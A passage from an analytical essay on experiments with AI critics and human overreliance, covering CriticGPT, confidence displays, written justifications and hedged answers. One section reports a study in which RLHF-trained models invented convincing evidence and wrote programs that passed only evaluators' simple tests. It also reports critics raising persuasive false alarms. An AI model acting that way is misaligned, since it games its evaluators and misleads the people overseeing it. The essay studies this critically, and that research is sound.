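*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at OpenAI. Labellers read a summary of one aspect of a story or article and listed every fault they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

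Labellers who saw AI critiques listed about 50% more faults than labellers working alone. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54%, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6. Some of the extra faults may have been false alarms. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a sound critique of a poor one.

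The deliberately misleading summaries provide firmer evidence, because their writers knew what was wrong with each one. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers also judged whether each fault the labellers listed was real. They accepted 71% of the faults listed with critiques and 73% of those listed without.

Assisted labellers raised more false alarms, although the two percentages are close. They listed 0.96 valid faults per summary and unassisted labellers listed 0.62, which implies about 0.39 and 0.23 invalid ones. So labellers with critiques listed roughly one extra false alarm for every two extra valid faults. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so some of the false alarms probably came straight from the model.

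The experiment did not test misleading critiques. Nobody planted false ones, so the results cannot show how often labellers would have accepted them.

The researchers had first tried a different task, in which labellers compared answers. They checked each choice against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people made labellers significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques helped so little that the improvement could have been noise.

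The researchers also had models revise summaries. Their largest models did this better with a critique than without one, but only when given the most promising of several critiques. Generating several revisions without any critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. A revision test therefore needs a group that revises without a critique, since a second attempt can improve a draft by itself.

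### Finding more bugs and inventing more

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the main difficulty as knowing whether a critique was right. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Raters then scored critiques of this code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

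CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But it flagged nonexistent and trivial problems much more often than people did.

One of CriticGPT's critiques concerned the file-access task that Perry and colleagues had used. The program was supposed to open files only in a folder called `/safedir`, but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in `/safedir_old` would pass. CriticGPT pointed out this kind of flaw, but it then exaggerated the seriousness of other issues in the same program.

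The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a starting point for their own reviews. The contractors often deleted comments and often kept them unchanged. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, though still more than reviews by people alone. So the contractors removed some false alarms, but nobody reported how many valid comments they also deleted. Raters preferred these joint reviews to human ones in 60% of comparisons. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to human ones at least as often.

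A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention a real bug, and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. Their system searched through 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ produces a longer critique that reports more real bugs and more false alarms. The researchers did not know which λ would be best for training a model.

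For someone revising her own work, the best setting depends on how well she filters comments. By the earlier net-effect formula, an extra comment is worth adding if its chance of being invalid is below

a_v·g / (a_v·g + a_i·h)

Suppose a harmful change does three times as much harm as a valid one does good. A reviser who accepts 90% of all comments, valid or not, will then do more harm than good if over 25% of the comments are invalid. That limit rises to 75% for a reviser who accepts 90% of valid comments but only 10% of invalid ones. A long list of doubtful comments could therefore improve the second reviser's program and make the first one's worse.

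Finding more bugs does not guarantee better verdicts either. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs worked, without running them. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, and they suspect the remaining bugs were too subtle for the critic.

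CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it criticised such an answer, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that it had found a serious problem. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Much of that difference may come from real errors that the first contractor missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT chose to criticise, and persuasive false alarms would also have lowered the ratings.

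### Training that rewards approval

A model that learns from people's approval may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had been through RLHF.

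The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong output, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Training rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the program from the model before training.

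Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software cut the stories so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true.

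They repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about 30% of that model's problem descriptions.

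They did not repeat the human evaluations either, which remain good evidence that people approved more of the trained models' mistakes when they had little time. But it is now doubtful how often ordinary RLHF would produce such models.

The same risk applies to critics, since CriticGPT was also trained on people's ratings. Its raters had a description of a known bug to check critiques against, but no description of the other problems it raised. If training made a critic's false alarms more convincing, a_i, the rate at which revisers accept invalid comments, would rise even if the critic raised no more false alarms than before.

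### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing critiques to raters, but warns that someone who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how much an assistant should show.

People judged whether sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with those of trained fact-checkers. An assistant based on Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups each saw a different selection or arrangement of this material, and a tenth group saw none of it.

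The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right about 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. When people saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they gained about 15 percentage points if the assistant was right and lost about 17 if it was wrong, so their overall improvement was not statistically significant. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they gained 8 points if the assistant was right and lost nothing if it was wrong.

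One reason may be that the quotations were often sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues counted the assistant as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, and did not check every piece of evidence. Their result therefore does not show that people can safely use misleading quotations.

Another group saw two opposing arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. They did not overrely on the assistant, but they were no more accurate than people without it. They had far more text to read than the other groups and may have ignored much of it.

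Extra pay for accuracy did not stop people from following wrong verdicts, although it had reduced overreliance in maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. To earn the bonus, people had to be at least 80% accurate, which may have seemed unachievable on such difficult sentences.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly without help, while those who saw the assistant's full output and its confidence judged only 70.0% correctly. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make raters with more practice less accurate, although some people took part in more than one of these later experiments, so the groups were less separate than before.

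### What probably holds for stronger models

Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often critics are wrong today. A better critic can find more bugs with the same number of false alarms, but it still has to either report or omit each doubtful problem, and a reviser still has to decide whether to believe what it reports.

The best division of work between people and AI may change as models improve. Across all 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the study used the assistant's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people elsewhere, and to 91.3% when those people saw the assistant's search results and quotations. This worked because people were more accurate than the assistant on the sentences it was unsure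 about. If a stronger model has no such weakness, or its confidence doesn't show where that weakness is, asking people to overrule the model could make the results worse.

A more capable critic may still share mistakes with the model it criticises. In one study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checked GPT-4's answers using research guidance from GPT-4 itself. If a model treats a false claim as true, it may leave that claim off its list of things to check.

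People who read the same critique can share its mistakes too. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers worked from one AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One conference paper is far too small a sample to show that the critique caused the agreement. But if all the reviewers accept the same critique, a majority vote among them cannot correct its mistakes.

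### Why revision is an imperfect test of a critic

Whether a revision improves a draft depends on both the critic's comments and the reviser's choices. Suppose two critics each make ten comments on a draft. Eight of the good critic's comments are valid, and five of the poor critic's are. Accepting a valid comment raises the draft's quality by 1, and accepting an invalid one lowers it by 3. The two revisers from the earlier example both accept 90% of valid comments, but the credulous one also accepts 90% of invalid comments, while the discerning one accepts only 10%.

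| Critic | Credulous reviser | Discerning reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Good (8 valid, 2 invalid) | +1.8 | +6.6 |
| Poor (5 valid, 5 invalid) | −9.0 | +3.0 |

A study that gave the good critic to credulous students and the poor one to discerning editors would rank the poor critic higher. The good critic would look even worse with a suspicious reviser who accepted only 10% of all comments, because the draft would improve by only 0.2. Developers' low adoption of AI reviewers' suggestions is hard to interpret for the same reason.

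Randomly assigning revisers to critics would make the ranking fairer, but it would not explain the scores. For that, compare each result with what an ideal reviser would achieve by accepting every valid comment and no invalid ones. Per comment, the shortfall is

(1 − q)·(1 − a_v)·g + q·a_i·h

The first part is the value of the valid comments the reviser rejected, and the second is the harm from the invalid ones she accepted. An ideal reviser would gain 8 from the good critic. The credulous reviser gained 1.8, because she lost 0.8 by rejecting valid comments and 5.4 by accepting invalid ones. Most of the shortfall therefore came from accepting invalid comments, not from a lack of useful ones.

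Researchers should report q along with the ideal score, because the ideal score does not penalize false alarms. A critic with nine valid comments among a hundred would score higher than the good critic, though few people would want to use it.

### A design that separates the critic from the reviser

Tao and colleagues planted flawed suggestions but did not grade the revised drafts. A fuller experiment would start with drafts whose faults experts had already identified, along with some sound drafts that a credulous reviser could make worse. The experts would write valid comments, and the researchers would make invalid versions of some of them. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used a similar method, in which language models introduced one type of error at a time into correct critiques of video captions to measure the effect of each type. A model did the revising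 in that study, but the same method would work with people.

The valid and invalid comments should be similar in length, tone and confidence. Otherwise, revisers might reject the invalid ones for their clumsy wording. The researchers would randomly assign people to receive mostly valid comments, an even mixture of valid and invalid comments, or no comments. The group without comments would show how much people improve a draft alone, and how often they miss errors that a critic fails to mention.

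For each comment, the software would record whether the reviser accepted the proposed change, made her own correction or did nothing. Graders would score the original and revised drafts without knowing which was which or what comments the reviser had seen. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they had a description of a known bug, so the graders should have the experts' list of faults. To estimate g and h, researchers could also apply changes one at a time and have graders score each draft.

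If everyone received the same comments, differences in a_v and a_i would show how well each reviser filters feedback. The researchers could then randomly assign similar revisers to real critics and have experts judge every comment to find each critic's q. They should measure a_v and a_i again, because acceptance also depends on how the critic writes. A critic with a low q might still word its few false alarms so convincingly that even discerning revisers accept them.

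## Tests of required justification and forced deliberation

An AI critic that makes few mistakes can still do harm if people accept everything it proposes. Tao and colleagues tried to change how people respond to suggestions by having students write down why they accepted or rejected each one. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), researchers have used decision-making tasks to test most measures against overreliance, and writing tasks to test only a few.

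### Giving a reason for each decision

The students were taking a data science course at an American university. They had 20 minutes to take a side in a debate about teaching methods and propose a way to test their position with data. Almost half of them said they had used AI while drafting.

GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each draft, one sound and one flawed on each of four topics. On theory, the flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. On data, it recommended an irrelevant source. On analysis, it drew an illogical conclusion from possible results. On writing, it recommended moving the hypothesis after a long background section, which does not suit a proposal.

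Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI can make mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Accept or reject only | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
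| d′ (approximate) | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| c (approximate) | −0.63 | −0.43 |

The last two rows are approximate because they come from rates pooled across all the students in a group, who probably differed in skill and caution.

Students who wrote reasons accepted significantly fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds. The small rise in their acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance. So the requirement mainly made students better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, and only slightly more cautious in general.

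Students who would otherwise have accepted everything can account for at most part of the improvement. The share who accepted all eight suggestions fell by 15 percentage points, so even if those students had rejected every flawed suggestion, average acceptance of flawed suggestions would have fallen by only 15 points, not 24. Students who were already selective probably made better choices too.

### Why separate decisions were not enough

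Chat assistants often list their proposed edits and then ask whether to apply them all. Tao and colleagues suspected that this design encourages people to accept everything, so they let a third group of 62 students accept all the suggestions, reject all of them, or choose some. In this group, 32% accepted everything, nearly the same as the 31% who did so in the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately.

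Each separate decision takes only a click, so a student who does not want to think can click "accept" eight times. Students who did this without having to give reasons took a median of 53 seconds, less than seven seconds per suggestion. Writing a reason without reading the suggestion is harder. In the simulated aircraft, students also had to respond to every event separately, yet Skitka found that 23.1% of those with the automated aid followed all six of its wrong recommendations.

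The 95% interval for the difference from the third group extends about 16 points either way, so separate decisions could have had a moderate effect. A software fault also prevented students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. The trial therefore cannot show whether separate decisions help people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones.

### The reasons students gave

Many students put little thought into their reasons. Those who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote vague approvals, such as "worth adding", or relied on a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good. Some who accepted the unsuitable structure repeated the AI's claim that it would improve the flow of the text.

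Students who rejected a flawed suggestion had not always found the flaw. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory said it was or might be false. Twenty-four said it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One student asked why anyone would propose evidence against their own side.

That student made the right decision, but the same reasoning could lead her to accept an invented theory that supported her argument or reject a real objection that her proposal ought to address. Students did better with the illogical conclusion, where 22 identified the faulty reasoning. They could find that error by thinking about the suggestion, but to spot an invented theory they would have to know the subject or search for the source.

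### Time, grades and realistic error rates

Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time spent on decisions was 297 seconds when reasons were required and 121 seconds when they were not, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Requiring reasons also reduced the number of flawed suggestions accepted by about one per student (4 × 0.24 = 0.96).

That is a good return because half of the suggestions were flawed. Suppose only 5% were flawed and the requirement still reduced acceptance of them by 24 points. The number of suggestions a student would have to justify to avoid one flawed change is then

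1 / (0.05 × 0.24) ≈ 83

At 22 seconds each, this would take about half an hour. Many people would spend that long to keep a fake reference out of a thesis, but not to avoid a misplaced comma. An assistant could ask for reasons only when a suggestion adds a fact, a source or a conclusion.

Some university teachers in Australia already ask students to write 50 to 75 words about each AI output. At that rate, eight suggestions would take 400 to 600 words, more than the average draft in this trial (359 words).

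Students who had to write reasons also spent longer on the suggestions, so the extra time may itself explain the improvement. Testing this would require a group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. If the hint had only made students more suspicious, however, they should also have rejected more sound suggestions, and they did not.

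The researchers did not grade the revised drafts, so the effect on quality was not measured. By the earlier formula for net effect, students without reasons would on average have worse drafts after revision if a flawed change did more than about 1.25 times as much harm as a sound change did good. With reasons, that threshold rises to about 2.1 times.

The activity did not count towards students' grades, which may have weakened the effect by giving them little motive to write careful reasons. Even careful reasons do not protect against errors that the assistant fails to mention, because students then have no suggestion to justify.

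### Accountability

People who have to write reasons may expect someone to read them. Written reasons could therefore work partly through accountability, the expectation of having to answer for one's decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a simulated flight task were less prone to automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

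Imposing accountability did not significantly change how professional pilots performed, however, in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also reported results for people who perceived themselves as accountable, which leaves the same doubt about cause and effect.

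Pilots are already accountable for their passengers' safety, so making them accountable to an experimenter may add little. The lawyers who filed invented quotations were accountable to a court and still did not check them. Accountability takes extra time only when it leads people to check more, whereas a requirement to give written reasons makes them write something when they decide.

### Delays, buttons and questions

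A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist or an enforced pause, that interrupts quick judgement to make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made recommendations and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

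Some people saw the recommendation and an explanation at once. Under the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how well people chose ingredients.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
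| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed wrong advice | — | 64% | 48% |

The second row is calculated from the other figures and the AI's 75% accuracy.

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice (19 of 41 points). They also seem to have made people reject more right advice, which explains why overall accuracy hardly changed. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2, so people became somewhat better at judging the advice and more reluctant to take it. Requiring written reasons, by comparison, led people to accept fewer flawed suggestions without measurably reducing their acceptance of sound ones, although the tasks were very different.

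Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people took to decide, but the waiting design added 30 seconds to every question. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though neither difference was statistically significant. Across all the designs, people tended to do best against wrong advice with the ones they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction could therefore pick one that protects people less from wrong advice.

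Another way to make people think is to give advice that implies the answer without stating it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated numbers from images, some of them with advice of this kind. The indirect advice reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not make people better at relying on good advice and rejecting bad.

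Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing questions in AI-assisted writing. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated. Before giving their final assessment, one group answered a question about what the AI had assumed at one step of its plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

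People who considered the AI's assumptions overlooked significantly fewer planted mistakes than those who considered a failed step. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend questions about assumptions. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the question about assumptions may have helped, the question about a failed step may have done harm, or both.

The published analysis is also inconsistent. In the raw results, the group that considered assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. In a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group had 0.45 times the odds of accurate feedback compared with people who answered no questions. The model ranks the four groups in the reverse of their raw order, and it reverses the finding that people were less accurate on tasks with planted mistakes. The simplest explanation is that the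 model predicts inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the question about assumptions more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback (1/0.45 ≈ 2.2). Until someone checks this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The questions did not significantly change how often people rejected sound drafts or how demanding they found the tasks. People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either question alone, although the combination showed no sign of working better.

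### Judging before seeing the advice

The radiographers answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis, while the radiologists saw its suggestion from the start, so those experiments could not show whether the order mattered. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the order in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

In their experiments, 623 laypeople judged whether skin marks were harmless moles or melanoma, a cancer, and 153 primary care physicians named possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Everyone judged 12 images twice. Half judged each image first without the AI's suggestion and then with it. The other half judged each image with the suggestion first, then reconsidered with it hidden. The suggestions were right about 80% of the time.

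The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. For laypeople, the estimated difference was half a percentage point, and the 95% interval excludes differences of more than about three points. For physicians, the interval includes differences of up to nine points.

These averages could still hide an effect on wrong advice. Only two of the 12 suggestions to each layperson were wrong, so a loss of 10 points on those images would lower overall accuracy by less than two points. To look for such an effect, the researchers counted people as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential laypeople by 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19.0 points, for those who also read a language model's explanation. The 153 physicians were split into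 eight groups of about 19, so that rise represents about four people.

The press accounts make stronger claims than these numbers support. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the university department where Xu works, describes physicians as noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a proposal that software should make users give their own diagnosis before it suggests other conditions to consider. This experiment does not show that doing so makes diagnoses more accurate, though it may still be good advice.

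Other evidence for deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which doing so improved people's decisions. In the experiment with meals, however, it worked no better than waiting or clicking a button.

Deciding first requires an extra judgement on every case, including those where the advice is right. Xu and colleagues gave everyone two rounds to keep the effort equal, so their experiment does not show how much time this adds in practice. They also did not find out which order people preferred.

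A writer has already made one judgement by choosing her words, but she has not yet considered what might be wrong with them. She could do this by listing the draft's weak points before opening the AI's comments. This might also reduce false reassurance, because she would have searched for errors before a lack of comments could discourage her from looking. None of these experiments tested the effect of listing weak points first.

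### Showing writers how much they copied

Welzel and Vincent built a reflective writing interface that shows people in real time how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. Four students thought aloud while using it to write three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. It seemed to make them more aware of how they were using the AI's text.

The study had four participants, no planted errors and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the display would reduce harmful adoptions or how much time it would add. A similarity score also doesn't distinguish a copied correction from a copied mistake. A writer could lower her score by rewording a false claim, which would leave the claim in her draft and make its source harder to trace.

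### Whether these measures mainly help people who know the subject

Tao and colleagues worry that asking students for reasons helps them apply knowledge they already have but doesn't teach them anything new. If only students who know the literature can recognise an invented theory, requiring reasons could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

A simple model shows when that would happen. Suppose a person accepts every suggestion she does not check, and a safeguard raises the share she checks from p₀ to p₁. If s is again the chance that a check exposes an invalid suggestion, her acceptance of invalid suggestions falls by

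(p₁ − p₀)·s

Suppose the safeguard raises the share of suggestions checked to 90%, from 70% for an expert with an s of 0.8 and from 20% for a beginner with an s of 0.2. The expert then accepts 16 percentage points fewer invalid suggestions, and the beginner accepts 14 points fewer. Their gains are similar because the beginner checked so little before. The beginner still accepts 82% of invalid suggestions, compared with 28% for the expert, so the gap between them grows slightly, from 52 to 54 points. With these values of s, the safeguard widens the gap whenever it raises the expert's checking by more than a quarter as much as the beginner's.

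The trial with written reasons offers some evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Students' acceptance of the invented theory fell at least as clearly as their acceptance of the illogical conclusion, although spotting the invention takes more knowledge. Many students rejected the theory without realising it was false, so they benefited without knowing the literature. But the researchers could not compare students with more and less knowledge, because the activity was anonymous and they had not tested anyone beforehand.

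Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. On the choice of ingredient, however, accuracy under wrong advice rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others. The groups differed more when people also had to choose the best replacement. Accuracy then rose from 2% to 11% for those who enjoy thinking and from 3% to 6% for the others. Only the first of these two rises was statistically significant, but that does not show that they differ from each other. The study also grouped people by how much they enjoy thinking, not by how much they know about carbohydrates.

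People who enjoy thinking showed the clearest gains from the forcing designs, but they liked and trusted those designs less than advice shown immediately, while other people rated both about equally. The people who enjoy thinking may therefore be the first to switch such a feature off.

Xu and colleagues found that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw any advice. Among laypeople, deferential people averaged 65.8% and the rest averaged 72.5%. Zewe describes this as a sign that the people who rely most on AI do worst without it. Part of the link follows from the definition of deferential, because someone who is bad at the task will often be wrong on both of the images that the AI gets wrong, whatever the AI suggests. Physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they would miss two such images about 78% of the time (0.885²) through lack of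 skill alone.

Medical students were more often deferential than physicians doing the same task, which fits the view that expertise protects people from wrong advice but does not show that experts gain more from a safeguard. To test that, researchers would have to measure people's knowledge first, randomly assign the safeguard within each level of knowledge, and compare the gains across levels.

A more specific question could help people who know little about the subject. Tao and colleagues suggest asking what evidence a student should seek before accepting a suggestion. A student can answer "Why do you accept this?" with "worth adding" and check nothing. To answer "Where did you find this source?", the student has to search a library catalogue, where a beginner can discover that a reference does not exist.

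## Tests of confidence displays, warnings and explanations

Giving written reasons takes time on every suggestion, good or bad. An AI assistant could save people some of that effort by showing which of its suggestions are most likely to be wrong. For example, it might attach a confidence percentage to each one or explain its reasoning so that mistakes are easier to see. These features help only if they make people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

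### What a confidence display has to get right

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nine in ten of the suggestions it marks "90%" should be valid.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them valid. If it marks every one "80%", it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviser learns nothing about which 20 to avoid. A more useful display would mark 80 suggestions "90%" and the other 20 "40%". If those figures are accurate, the first group contains 72 valid suggestions and 8 invalid ones, and the second contains 8 valid and 12 invalid. A reviser who accepts only the first group accepts 90% of the valid suggestions and 40% of the invalid ones. Her d′ is about 1.5, even if she knows nothing about the subject.

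Now suppose the marks look the same, but 80% of the suggestions are valid whichever mark they carry. The same reviser accepts 80% of the valid suggestions and 80% of the invalid ones, so her d′ is 0. If each invalid change does three times as much harm as a valid one does good, her draft improves by 16 (64 − 3 × 16). It would have improved by 48 if the marks had been accurate, and by 20 if she had ignored them and accepted everything, so an uninformative display can be worse than none.

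A display can also sort suggestions well while showing confidence figures that are too high. If the assistant marked the same two groups "99%" and "75%", the lower figure would still mark the riskier suggestions, but a reviser who checks only suggestions marked below 50% would check none of them.

For a confidence display to help, people also have to use it. In Dey and colleagues' study, the science-essay charts showed confidence levels, but students still acted on false alarms.

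### A confidence signal for each case

Qazi and colleagues' second trial, in 2026, used a signal of this kind. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases, three of which came with advice containing planted errors. Doctors in the treated group saw a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, along with the model's baseline accuracy. Only the colours could help them identify the flawed advice, because the baseline figure was the same for every case and could at most make them more cautious in general.

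Planted errors probably make such a signal look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the mistakes and the model did not generate them, so a model asked to assess the altered advice might well detect the problem. A model may assign as much confidence to its own mistakes as to its correct answers. A trial with planted errors can show how doctors respond to a good signal, but it can't show whether a model can provide one.

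The DeepMind study of factual sentences gives some idea of how well a model's own confidence can flag its mistakes. If the assistant had low confidence only on the 280 difficult sentences, its confidence was informative, because it was right on 60.5% of those and on about 92% of the others. But a signal based on that confidence would still have marked about 125 of its 236 mistakes, more than half, as safe.

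### Uncertainty in words

A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of showing a number, and people respond strongly to the wording. In a trivia task described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The wording of models at the time did not justify this much reliance, since about 47% of their confident answers were wrong when the researchers prompted them to state their confidence.

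Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of hedges that gave no clue to whether an answer was right. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. For some of these people, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one.

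People who saw the first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal hedges made no significant difference (67.9%). People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, with and without a hedge. One can use these figures to calculate how often people accepted each kind of answer, and to estimate what would happen if the hedges appeared in different places. The estimates in the last two rows assume that people react to a hedge the same way wherever it appears.

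| Where hedges appear | "I'm not sure": right / wrong answers accepted | d′ | "It's not clear": right / wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On no answers | 92% / 56% | 1.26 | 95% / 67% | 1.18 |
| On all answers | 89% / 48% | 1.29 | 83% / 52% | 0.91 |
| Only on wrong answers | 92% / 48% | 1.47 | 95% / 52% | 1.58 |
| Only on right answers | 89% / 56% | 1.08 | 83% / 67% | 0.51 |

Hedging on an answer made people less willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell which it was. Hedging would help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones if the AI hedged mainly when it was wrong, and would hinder them if it hedged mainly when it was right. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

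People in the first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers than the group without hedges, even when those answers carried no hedge (56% compared with 67%). Seeing doubt in some answers may have made them check the others too. They reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching can help people tell right answers from wrong ones because it adds evidence that the AI did not provide.

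In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its usual explanations. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they became better at telling likely right answers from likely wrong ones. This fits the estimates in the table, although the study measured people's beliefs about the answers, not changes to their own work.

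### Labels, percentages and highlighting

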